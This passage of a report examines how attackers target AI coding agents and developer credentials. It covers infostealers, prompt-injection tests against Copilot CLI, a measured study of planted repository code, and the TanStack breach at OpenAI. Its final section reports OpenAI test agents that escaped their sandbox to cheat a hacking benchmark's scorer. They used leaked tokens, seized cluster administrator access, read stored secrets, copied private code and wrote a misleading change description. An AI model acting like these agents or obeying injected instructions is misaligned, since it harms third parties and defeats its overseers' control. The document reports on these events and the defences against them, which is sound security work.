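Criminals have since also begun stealing the keys that developers use to log in to coding agents. The usual tool is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, login sessions and other valuable data from a computer. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes one such program, Aoki, using findings that the security company Symantec published on 15 October. Early versions of Aoki, which researchers first saw in 2026, took data from browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets, but not from AI tools. New versions also take API keys and session tokens for Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and several other assistants, as well as credentials for Amazon's cloud.

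A thief can sell a stolen AI key or use the service at the victim's expense. Symantec's researchers compare such keys to payment card data, but warn that they can also lead to the repositories, cloud services and build pipelines connected to the developer's account. Session tokens are particularly useful to a thief because the service issues them after login, so whoever copies one may not need the password or the second login factor. Coker gives no count of victims and reports no case of anyone using the stolen keys to enter a company's systems. Symantec does not know who operates Aoki, but infers from its focus on cryptocurrency that the motive is money.

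Other infostealers also target AI tools and accounts. Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) describes Kynx, a subscription product with a separate component for stealing data from eight AI coding tools. Boero (2026), in *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*, reports that Check Point discovered Aokigahara, which targets AI accounts and developers' secrets and may or may not be related to Aoki. The security company Gen Digital found two more, Amatera and Remus, although its figures count detections, not successful thefts. Gen Digital also notes that an agent's local files may include conversation histories as well as tokens, so a thief can learn which of the victim's projects are valuable.

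At least one theft of this kind has succeeded. Apostol's *Infostealer Evolves to Target AI Agents, OpenClaw Configurations* reports that the security company Hudson Rock found an infostealer had taken a victim's entire configuration for the OpenClaw assistant, including its memory files, in a broad sweep of the disk.

Keys for AI services still make up only about 5% of the secrets infostealers steal, according to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), and most of them are OpenAI API keys. Amazon cloud credentials make up 46%, Google Cloud credentials 13% and GitHub tokens roughly 10%. A cloud credential can give a thief direct access to a company's infrastructure, whereas a coding agent's login does so only if the developer has connected the agent to that infrastructure.

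## Hidden instructions that make agents send out secrets

The Nx attacker had to get a program onto each victim's machine before using the agents there. With prompt injection, an attacker can instead write instructions into a web page, a document or a code project and wait for an agent to read them. In early October 2026, the security company Adversa AI reported a test in which GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, read a single web page and sent a file of production secrets to the researchers' server. The file arrived within 28 seconds. GitHub declined to treat the result as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to show the agent untrusted material.

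### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection works because nothing in a model's context enforces a separation between the developer's request and text written by strangers. Vendors can label each source and train the model to put the developer's request first, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. If a web page contains a sentence that looks like part of the job, the model may act on it.

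Older software has a better remedy for the same problem. A program can send a database its command and its data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no reliable equivalent. An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds, because much of its work is following them. A developer who asks an agent to install a library expects it to follow the installation guide, which a stranger probably wrote. The model has to judge which instructions serve the developer's purpose, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

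Obeying a stranger does little harm if the agent can do little. For an injection to steal a secret, three conditions have to hold:

- The agent can reach the secret.
- The agent reads text that an outsider could have written.
- The agent can send data to a place where the outsider can collect it.

BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft, applies the same reasoning beyond coding. An assistant that reads email, summarises shared documents or looks at web pages is also exposed if it handles sensitive data, takes in untrusted content and produces output.

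Suppose Noor, the invented developer from the first section, asks her agent to read a charting library's documentation, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send out any cloud keys. If the agent cannot open the file that holds Noor's key, it has no key to send. If it reads only text that Noor's colleagues wrote, it never sees the attacker's instruction. If it cannot send anything out, the key stays within Noor's session. Removing any one of these three conditions is enough to stop this theft, although an injected agent could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

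Most coding agents meet all three conditions in ordinary use. They need credentials to test a program against a database, they read other people's code and documentation, and they use the network to install packages. They can also send data out without contacting a suspicious server, by posting a public comment or creating a public repository. The agents in the PixelLeak case sent data out this way without any attacker. Developers can restrict outbound connections or require approval for each action, but both measures interfere with the agent's work.

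### The Copilot CLI test

Heaton describes Adversa's test, in which researchers ran Copilot CLI in its autopilot mode, where the agent carries out successive steps without asking. They asked it to read a web page they had prepared. The agent found hidden instructions on the page and treated them as its own plan. It then sent out the contents of a file in which many projects keep the passwords and keys for their live systems. The screen gave the user no indication that a file had left the machine.

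The researchers played both attacker and victim in this demonstration, and no outsider obtained a real company's secrets. The access such a file would give depends on the project, but production secrets usually belong to live databases and cloud services. A thief with working secrets might therefore get from a developer's machine to infrastructure without going through a code repository. That step is an inference, since the test ended when the file arrived.

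A developer would have had little chance to step in, because the agent took only 28 seconds and people use autopilot so that they don't have to watch. The lack of any sign on the screen may matter more than the speed, because an owner can revoke a stolen password in minutes, but only after learning of the theft.

The result also depended on the model used. One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Heaton doesn't name the models or say how many attempts the researchers made, so the 50% may be rough. Even a much lower rate would be useful to an attacker, because the same web page can reach many agents with no extra work and only some of them need to follow its instructions.

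Copilot CLI has a setting that lets it pick the model itself, and according to Adversa, the user then "does not choose, and does not see" which model is at work. Two developers could make the same request with the same settings, and the agent could send out only one developer's file. GitHub advises customers who run the agent from scripts to set a model explicitly so that it behaves consistently. Developers who do this know which model is reading the page, but they still need to know whether that model refuses hidden instructions. Even a model that refuses one wording might follow another, as in the Nx attack.

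### The dispute over responsibility

GitHub told the news site The Register that its reason was the user's choice to point the agent at untrusted content. It applies the same rule across its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. In a post about the programme, GitHub argues that some attacks work only if the victim actively engages with an attacker's material, and that the security boundary in those cases is the user's decision to trust that material. So prompt injection through content that users deliberately feed to an AI system, for example, generally does not qualify for a reward. GitHub still asks for reports of "a way to bypass an actual security control" that affects users who have not actively trusted malicious content.

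This position is defensible. Nobody knows how to make a language model resist every injection, so if each success counted as a vulnerability, researchers could file new reports indefinitely, whatever GitHub patched. GitHub cannot inspect everything its customers' agents read, whereas the customer knows where a page came from and decides whether to let the agent work unsupervised. GitHub's documentation also warns against giving Copilot CLI overly permissive settings outside a sandbox, and following that advice would have reduced the danger.

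The argument wrongly treats two decisions as one. A developer who asks an agent to read a page has not agreed to give the page's author the company's passwords. Similarly, when an unfamiliar web page manages to read files from a visitor's disk, the browser's maker treats the failure as a vulnerability, even though the visitor chose to open the page.

The developer in Adversa's test also lacked the information to make a real decision, because the instructions were hidden, the agent gave no sign that it was sending a file, and with automatic selection the developer would not have known which model was running. GitHub has more control over this risk than the customer does. Two of the models refused to carry out the attack, so GitHub could presumably lower the risk by changing which models the automatic setting picks. It could also make the agent ask before sending a file to a new address, even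 in autopilot.

Heaton concludes from GitHub's answer that the company has left customers responsible for what the agent reads and what it can access. He recommends keeping production secrets off developers' machines, choosing the model manually, and turning confirmation prompts back on when the agent reads unfamiliar material. These precautions are sensible whoever is right, but they require every customer to know about a danger that GitHub could reduce for all of them at once.

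GitHub has taken a similar position before. In July 2025, the security company Tenable contacted it about a prompt injection in Copilot Chat, the conversational version of the assistant. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, GitHub said that it would not release a fix. It considered the matter covered by Workspace Trust, a feature of the code editor VS Code that asks users whether they trust a project's authors before enabling everything in it. This has the same drawback as the answer to Adversa, because users have to decide about a whole project, often before reading any of it.

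A flaw that another researcher found in Copilot Chat the month before had a different outcome. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how the flaw let an outsider silently take secrets and source code from private repositories. It scored 9.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. The attack combined prompt injection with a way around one of GitHub's own protections, so it was the kind of flaw for which GitHub accepts responsibility. GitHub fixed it by turning off all image display in Copilot Chat, which closed the route by which the data left. The model became no better at recognising hidden instructions, but closing that route was enough because a theft requires all three conditions.

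The researcher demonstrated CamoLeak by taking Amazon cloud keys and the private description of an unpublished security flaw. BlackFog notes that the method suited short, valuable strings rather than bulk data. Such a channel could not have carried terabytes of model weights, but it could carry a cloud key, which a thief can then use over a faster connection.

Vendors other than GitHub face the same questions. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports a class of vulnerabilities in the web browsers built into five products: Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could use them to steal credentials, open local files and even get agents to turn off their own safeguards. A safeguard that the agent can turn off gives little protection against injection, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls the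 safeguard.

### Agents in build pipelines

Companies also run coding agents in build pipelines, where no developer is watching. In an example from GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, a pipeline starts the agent to write a test coverage report and gives it a GitHub token through an environment variable. The documentation also describes a setting that stops the agent from asking clarifying questions.

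An agent in this position can easily meet all three conditions. It holds at least one token, and the pipeline may hold others for publishing software or reaching a cloud account. If the project is public, strangers may be able to submit bug reports or propose code changes, and an agent that sorts or reviews these will read what they write. Its token may also let it post comments or change files that those strangers can see. The harm a hidden instruction could do depends on the token's permissions and on which events start the agent.

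In the Nx case, the attacker gained access to the publishing token through a flawed check on proposed changes, without using an agent. An agent that reads proposed changes could give an attacker similar access through persuasive text alone, without such a flaw. This is an inference from how the two systems work.

GitHub's argument about the user's choice is harder to apply to a pipeline, where the stranger who opens the bug report chooses what the agent reads and no user decides whether to trust the report. The project's maintainers had decided earlier to connect the agent to incoming reports and give it a token. They can limit the damage by giving an agent that reads public submissions a read-only token and keeping the publishing secrets in a separate pipeline.

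### Planted code in a repository

Attackers can reach an agent through a code repository as well as a web page. Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI systems, demonstrated this with Claude Code in the summer of 2026. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), a repository that looked clean could let an outsider steal the user's credentials and control the machine remotely.

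A demonstration of this kind shows that an attack can work, but not how often. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) measured the rate in 1,920 runs and examined whether it depends on the developer's habits, such as which task they hand over and how carefully they word the request. The researchers planted harmful code in the project, so the agent only had to run it in the course of its work, rather than obey a hidden message as in the Copilot CLI attack.

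The researchers took 20 real open-source projects, five in each of four programming languages, and planted code in files that the agent would probably use for its task. The code tried to send a dummy secret to a server inside the sealed test environment, and the attack counted as successful if the secret arrived. A separate language model read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had given a warning or refused to continue, which also counted as a warning. The researchers checked its judgements against human ones.

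In the main experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, carried out four common tasks. Each task had four wordings and three sets of standing instructions, which made 48 combinations. Each combination had 40 runs across 20 projects and two versions of the planted code.

| Task given to the agent | Runs in which the secret got out | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
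| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

The secret leaked in about 23% of runs, averaged over the four tasks. None of the four intervals overlap, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues report a 4.5-fold gap between the highest and lowest rates, but the ratio of those rates is about 5.3.

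Running tests was the most dangerous task, and agents warned the user less often during it than when installing a project. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent asked to run tests treats the test files as tools for the job and doesn't inspect them. An agent fixing a bug or adding a feature reads and edits selected parts of the code, so it is less likely to run the planted part. The low rates for those tasks therefore don't show that the agent recognised the danger.

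The 45.5% shows that a developer cannot count on the agent to check an unfamiliar project before running it. It does not measure a risk that agents created, because a developer who ran the same tests by hand would presumably have run the planted code too. All the rates apply only if an attacker has already changed the project, through an accepted contribution or a maintainer's stolen account. They do not measure how common poisoned projects are.

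#### How the user's wording changed the results

To find realistic wordings, the researchers collected screenshots of requests to coding agents from the social networks X and Xiaohongshu, which yielded 635 usable prompts. They sorted these into 15 styles and picked three to compare with a plain baseline: one chatty and vague, one extremely short and indirect, and one hurried and full of typos. A language model then rewrote each task in each style without changing the substance of the request.

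The very short requests led to fewer thefts. After adjusting for the task and the standing instructions, they multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 0.71 (confidence interval 0.51 to 0.98), which would lower a 25% success rate to about 19%. Requests with typing errors led to slightly more thefts and fewer warnings, but these differences could be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the effect of short requests. In their summary, they say the agent does less work when it has little information, so it often stops before it reaches the planted code. In their discussion of the results, they say the agent explores the project more thoroughly and comes across the planted files. If the first explanation is right, the developer gains some safety only because the agent leaves the job unfinished, which would be a poor reason to write vague requests.

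The evidence on wording is also weaker than the evidence on tasks. The interval for short requests comes close to 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers had chosen the three styles because they differed most from the baseline in a trial on part of the same benchmark, and choosing this way tends to exaggerate differences. The study therefore gives developers more reason to pay attention to what the agent is about to run than to how the request is phrased.

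#### Security rules and other agents

The researchers tested the agent with no standing instructions, with ordinary productivity instructions, and with the same productivity instructions plus security rules. The security rules included, for example, asking before using the network and not running unverified code. With these rules, the agent warned users more often, but the researchers found no clear reduction in successful attacks. In many runs, the warning came after the code had sent the secret.

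A late warning is still somewhat useful because it alerts the developer to replace the secret, which the silent theft in Adversa's test would not have done. But the result is a reason not to rely on written rules for prevention. A written rule is just more text in the model's input, and it works only if the model applies it at the right moment. A network restriction outside the model would apply even if the model failed to detect the problem.

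Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with three other setups: Codex with GPT-5.5, the open-source agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all of them, running tests was the most dangerous task and drew the fewest warnings. Overall leak rates varied considerably and were highest in the two Codex setups, this one and the one in the main experiment. OpenCode leaked less than the main experiment's setup even though both used GPT-5.4, so the software around the model must account for some of the difference.

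All of these models date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones that may notice more hidden instructions. The differences between tasks may last longer than the exact rates, because they depend partly on which files each task makes the agent run.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Real attacks have also begun to target coding agents. Heaton cites a report by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, on a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages. The worm steals cloud keys and deployment secrets from developers' machines. It also changes project settings so that opening the project or launching a coding agent there runs the worm again. The agent's software runs the command at startup, so the worm does not need to persuade the model. If a developer commits the altered settings, they reach every colleague who downloads the project, so Heaton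 recommends reviewing changes to agent settings as carefully as changes to code.

Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* describes a more direct attempt, which Unit 42 reported on 5 December 2026. An identical page addressed to coding agents appeared on 531 websites. The page is presented as a backup service and contains instructions to copy a project's entire recorded history to an outside server. Of the 523 sites with a known address, 521 were in two neighbouring blocks of addresses at one hosting company, which suggests a single operator.

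An agent that obeyed would hand over the project's source code and any secret a developer had ever committed, including those deleted from the current version. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent has obeyed, and it has not connected to the server that would receive the copies. The pages are therefore evidence that somebody is writing instructions for agents on a large scale, but not that anyone has lost code or credentials. Abbi Labs advises developers to check which outside servers their projects are set to copy to, and to make their agents ask before adding a new server or sending code to it.

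## The theft of credentials from OpenAI's code repositories in May 2026

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free libraries for building web applications. The packages stole credentials from the machines that installed them, including two OpenAI employees' machines. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that some of the credentials in its internal code repositories had been stolen. The repositories also contained the keys OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so it replaced those keys and told all its Mac users to update.

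Neither OpenAI nor TanStack reported that an AI agent caused the leak. The attacker submitted the malicious code under the name "claude", but TanStack found that the identity was invented and was not Anthropic's model. The case is relevant because it shows what an intruder could reach from a developer's machine at a frontier AI laboratory, and an attacker who took over a coding agent on that machine could have started with similar access.

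### How the attack reached developers

According to TanStack's post-mortem, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, the attacker proposed a code change that triggered an automated check. The check saved contaminated files, which TanStack's release pipeline later reused. When a maintainer accepted an unrelated change that evening, the pipeline ran the attacker's code. The code obtained a temporary publishing credential and released the malicious versions within six minutes, so the attacker did not need to steal a publishing token.

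TanStack was using the publishing system that Nx adopted after its own attack, so there was no long-lived token to steal. The system accepted the malicious versions because they came from TanStack's own pipeline. Nx also requires a person to approve each release, but TanStack did not.

Outside researchers reported the malicious versions, as TanStack had no monitoring of its own releases. This took about 20 minutes according to TanStack's post-mortem, although the times listed there suggest 24 to 30. The project was also lucky that the malicious code broke its automated tests, which attracted attention. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the versions itself, because npm's rules prevent this when other packages depend on them. Developers could therefore still install them for hours more, until npm's staff intervened.

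The malware looked for cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys developers use to log in to servers. It also searched for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them, so each victim could spread the attack. In its security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (OSV, 2026), TanStack tells developers to treat any machine that installed an affected version that day as compromised and to replace every credential the installation could have reached.

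TanStack was one target in a larger campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket dates the campaign to 29 April and suspects a group called TeamPCP. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts 404 malicious versions on 11 May alone, across more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, the Python package registry. The campaign was still compromising new packages in late August.

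### From two devices to the code repositories

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attack infected two employee devices on the company's corporate network. Investigators then saw unauthorised access and attempts to extract credentials in "a limited subset" of the internal repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI confirmed that the attackers had taken "limited credential material" from those repositories and that the attack had affected no other information or code in them.

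As in the Nx attack, an attacker got from developer machines to code repositories, this time at a company that trains frontier models. The attacker could reach only the repositories that the employees had permission to access. OpenAI did not explain exactly how the attacker got from the devices to the repositories. The malware collected GitHub tokens, so the attacker probably used the employees' own tokens, but the malware may also have searched copies of the code on their machines.

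OpenAI also did not say how many repositories were affected or what the stolen credentials were for. "Limited" could describe a handful of minor test passwords or one powerful cloud key. The company responded as though the thief might have seen more than OpenAI could confirm. It replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, ended the employees' login sessions, isolated the affected systems, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired an outside forensics firm.

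### What a signing certificate does

The most sensitive material OpenAI identified in the repositories was for code signing. A software company signs an app by using a private key to compute a signature from the app's contents. Apple or another authority issues the company a certificate confirming that the key belongs to the company. A computer can use the certificate to check that the key's holder signed the app and that nobody has altered it since. The check cannot detect that a key has been stolen, so a thief can use it to sign a harmful program that appears to come from the company.

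After breaking into OpenAI, an attacker could have used the company's keys to attack its users through a fake app. The attacker would still have had to persuade people to install it, for example through a link in an advertisement or email, and OpenAI warned users not to install its apps from such links. The affected Mac apps included the coding agent Codex. A convincing fake would have been particularly dangerous because developers expect Codex to read their files and run commands.

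OpenAI found no malicious software signed with its certificates. It called their replacement a precaution and did not say whether the stolen credentials included the signing keys. The main text of its statement lists keys for iOS, macOS and Windows, and the Q&A below it adds Android.

### Why Mac users had to update

Apple also requires developers who distribute Mac apps outside its store to submit each version for an automated malware check called notarization. By default, macOS blocks new apps that have not passed. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize any new app signed with the old certificate, so a fake would have worked only if the user deliberately overrode the warning.

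OpenAI still had to revoke the old certificate, but this would also block new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps. It therefore gave Mac users until 12 June to install versions with the new certificate, and said it would revoke the old one sooner if it saw any misuse. *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* gives a deadline of 26 June for certain apps, so OpenAI may have extended it. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything.

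Many Mac users had already been through a certificate replacement a few weeks earlier. On 31 March, attackers published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library, and the pipeline that signed OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran it. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware had probably not obtained the signing certificate, partly because of when it ran, but replaced the certificate anyway. It had planned to finish revoking the old certificate on 8 May, three days before the TanStack attack. The app versions listed in OpenAI's two statements indicate that the Mac certificate exposed in May was the replacement.

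Revoking a certificate disrupts anyone who misses the notice. According to heise online's *Alleged malware*, Macs began flagging older versions of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's Atlas browser as malware and moving them to the trash. The apps were genuine, but macOS no longer accepted their certificate. OpenAI also told businesses that allow only approved software to update their rules if they check its certificate directly.

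### Protections that had not reached the two devices

After the Axios incident, OpenAI sped up its work on three protections: tighter security for credentials in its build pipeline, package manager settings that refuse very new releases, and software that checks where packages came from. It was introducing these in phases when the TanStack attack happened. The two infected devices did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have stopped them from downloading the malicious package.

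The waiting period for new releases is the protection most likely to have prevented the theft. Researchers identified the malicious TanStack versions within half an hour, so even a one-day delay would have kept them off the devices. OpenAI did not disclose the length of its delay. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception, and it protects a company only if others examine the package in the meantime.

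Checking a package's origin may have helped less. Unlike the malicious Nx packages, which lacked a signed record of origin, the TanStack versions came from the project's real pipeline. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a later attack in the same campaign in which all ten malicious versions had valid records of origin. Such a record can show which pipeline built a package, but not whether an attacker had tampered with the pipeline.

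By 10 April, OpenAI had identified the lack of a waiting period as one cause of the Axios incident, but a month later the devices of two employees with access to signing keys still had none. Large companies normally phase in such changes, since a faulty setting could stop every developer from working. Putting these employees' devices first would have reduced the risk without speeding up the whole rollout.

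### What OpenAI ruled out

OpenAI stated some of its findings more firmly than others. "No evidence" means investigators looked for something and did not find it. How reassuring that is depends on what records they had and how long they had been looking.

| Subject | What OpenAI reported on 13 May |
|---|---|
| Other information or code in the affected repositories | Confirmed that the attack did not affect it |
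| Customers' passwords and API keys | Not affected |
| Published software | Checked, with no unauthorised changes found |
| User data, production systems and intellectual property | No evidence of access or compromise |
| Use of the stolen credentials, or further access by the attacker | None identified |
| Model weights | Not mentioned |

A theft of code can go unnoticed for months, as one did at CrowdSec, a French security company. *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company traced the theft of about 170 private repositories to the TanStack attack. An attacker copied them on 22 May through the account of an employee who had just left and whose access CrowdSec had kept open. The company learned of it only when the code appeared on a forum on 16 September. The stolen token had left no trace in the GitHub logs that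 CrowdSec could check.

At the end of May, CrowdSec could truthfully have said it had no evidence of a theft. OpenAI was in a better position, because it had found the infected devices, ended the sessions and replaced the credentials within two days. But less time had passed between the attack and OpenAI's statement than between the attack and the copying at CrowdSec, so the statement could not rule out later use of anything the investigators had missed. Someone tried the only usable credential in CrowdSec's stolen code on 17 August, three months after the theft.

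The French AI developer Mistral also updated its public account in stages. In its advisory, Mistral (2026) reported one affected developer device and no impact on its global infrastructure. It also reported that the worm had led to tampered releases of the packages customers use to connect to its models. The npm releases did not work, but the PyPI release could steal credentials and was available for roughly three hours. The attack therefore reached software that Mistral supplied to others, whereas OpenAI found no sign that this had happened with its own software.

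TeamPCP later offered Mistral data for sale. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said that the data was not part of its core code. This may be consistent with the advisory, since a company may not count its code host as part of its infrastructure. But customers who read only the advisory could easily have assumed that the attackers had not reached Mistral's code.

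Independent checks can make such statements more convincing. Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company that received a ransom demand after the same attack, found that the intruders had reached only its GitHub environment. It then gave Mandiant access to its logs for a separate audit, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). OpenAI's forensics firm may have done similar work, but OpenAI did not name the firm or report its findings in the May statement. Sharma adds that a supplier can describe only its own environment, so businesses that use its products still need to check theirs.

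### What is known about the model weights

OpenAI did not mention model weights in its statement. Its finding of "no evidence" about its intellectual property and production systems presumably covers them, since the weights are among its most valuable intellectual property and its production systems need them to run its models. However, the finding does not confirm that nobody reached the weights.

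OpenAI confirmed that the attacker took only credentials from the affected repositories, and it found no sign that the attacker had used them to gain further access.

The attack therefore reached the second of the four links, the code repositories, and yielded credentials that might have given access to the third, the infrastructure. That depends on the credentials' permissions, which OpenAI has not described. If they gave access only to test systems, the attackers could not have used them to reach the weights. If one of them belonged to a pipeline that handles models, OpenAI may have prevented a much more serious theft by replacing its credentials quickly.

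## The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No person directed them. They started with access tokens that Hugging Face users had left in public. Within three days they had production credentials, administrator access to groups of servers, and copies of private source code. On 19 July, agents in another test run read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own cloud.

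The agents entered Hugging Face through a production server and found credentials there that gave them access to the code, whereas the attackers in the Nx and TanStack cases started on developers' machines and moved from there to code repositories. Investigators reconstructed the agents' steps from logs and the agents' own records, so these steps count as observed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. For 19 July the public has only OpenAI's account, although OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

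### Tokens that users had left in public

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. It then posted the tokens on an improvised message board that agents in other test runs could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the outside review, mentions only two working credentials, but one would have been enough for the next step.

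The tokens carried no special privileges. Their write permission let the agents upload files as the tokens' owners could, which anyone with a Hugging Face account can do. The agents tried to open accounts throughout 10 July, but OpenAI told the reviewers that it had not seen any attempt succeed. The leaked tokens let the agents upload files without accounts of their own.

A read-only token is enough for a program that only downloads models or data, and it could not have been used to upload the file that the agents used next. Nobody has said what the owners used their tokens for, so some may have needed write access. If the owners had replaced their tokens after exposing them, the agents could not have used any of the exposed tokens this way.

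OpenAI's agents had used other people's credentials before the July break-in. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file that its task required. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that these events were connected to the July break-in. During that break-in, the agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, according to an update to OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and they only read from the other two.

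### A server that disclosed its own secrets

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return its own environment variables. The server was one of many workers that open users' datasets so that the website can show a preview. Its variables held live credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and cloud storage. Half an hour after the upload, those credentials were on the message board, though the agent had not yet run any commands on the server.

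A worker has to read a dataset to preview it. Because it routinely opens files from strangers, it is also one of the machines most likely to receive a malicious one. Yet the credentials in its environment gave access to much more than the file it was processing. One agent took a production credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. Another used a worker's credential to copy rows from a private dataset into a public one. MITRE objects to keeping secrets in environment variables because this exposes them to programs that don't need them, and here the exposed program handled untrusted files.

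The agents shared stolen secrets on a message board, which multiplied the effect of each theft. A secret that one agent posted was available within minutes to any agent that read the board, including agents that started later. After a second agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

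### From one worker to whole clusters

That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a worker for the first time. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one of the machines the workers ran on. The credentials they found determined what they could do next.

One agent, running OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained temporary credentials for a worker's machine. The credentials let it read information about that machine and the worker on it, but the system denied its requests for a wider list of what was running and for stored secrets. The credentials' permissions were limited fairly closely to the machine's task, and the agent gained no further access with them.

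Another agent found a credential that gave far more access. A worker's account could read a secret belonging to the tool that Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters, which are groups of servers run as single systems. With that secret, the agent could list about 54 destinations. According to *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary by the security vendor SOC Prime, several clusters shared this credential, which had broad administrator permissions. Hugging Face reported that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*.

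Sharing one credential with full permissions saves administrators from creating a credential for each cluster and working out which permissions the tool needs. These shortcuts meant that a break-in at a dataset preview service could spread to unrelated servers. OpenAI describes slightly less control. It says the agents gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a highly privileged program in another. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

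### The stored keys and the source code

As administrators, the agents could read the secrets stored inside the clusters. One production store held 136 keys, according to trackr.live. By the evening of 12 July, the agents had database credentials, cloud keys, three types of token for the company's messaging platform, a private key for its code repositories and dozens of keys for outside services. They tested whether several of these worked. Anyone who can open a shared store gets every key in it, although a single program rarely needs more than a few.

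One of the keys let new machines join Hugging Face's private network. SOC Prime reports that the agents used it repeatedly to enrol machines they controlled. This gave those machines an insider's network access, which got the agents past the protection around the code repositories. The agents could have reused the key much less if it had worked for only one machine.

Early on 13 July, the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Their credential for the code host allowed them to write as well as read, and one agent used it to change a private repository, submit the change as a draft proposal and start the build pipeline. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent gave the change an innocuous but inaccurate description. The proposal was closed unmerged, and nothing from it reached a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that the company checked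 its published packages and container images, the bundles from which it runs software, and found them clean.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach asks readers to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. For example, the agents used the pipeline only to make a network connection, but the same kind of access led to malicious releases in the Nx attack.

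The agents also obtained a signing key that Hugging Face uses to issue access tokens. Anyone with such a key can make tokens that the platform's storage accepts, even for users whose credentials never leaked. An agent made one and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The 14 original tokens could have opened that file only if its owner was among the 14 users.

### Why the agents wanted credentials

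The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model receives software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden value. In its first disclosure, OpenAI explained the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, which is roughly right, though later reports describe a more complicated motive.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden values without doing the tasks. They then assumed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject values obtained this way, so they tried to learn how it worked. They thought Hugging Face might hold the scorer's code or records of earlier attempts.

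Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials generally. The researchers did not check these classifications in detail and warn that their AI assistants often made mistakes. Still, the last figure suggests that many agents saw credentials as useful beyond opening any particular file.

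The assumption about the scorer was wrong because OpenAI's version checked only the value. The agents could have submitted what they had at the start, so the attack gained them nothing.

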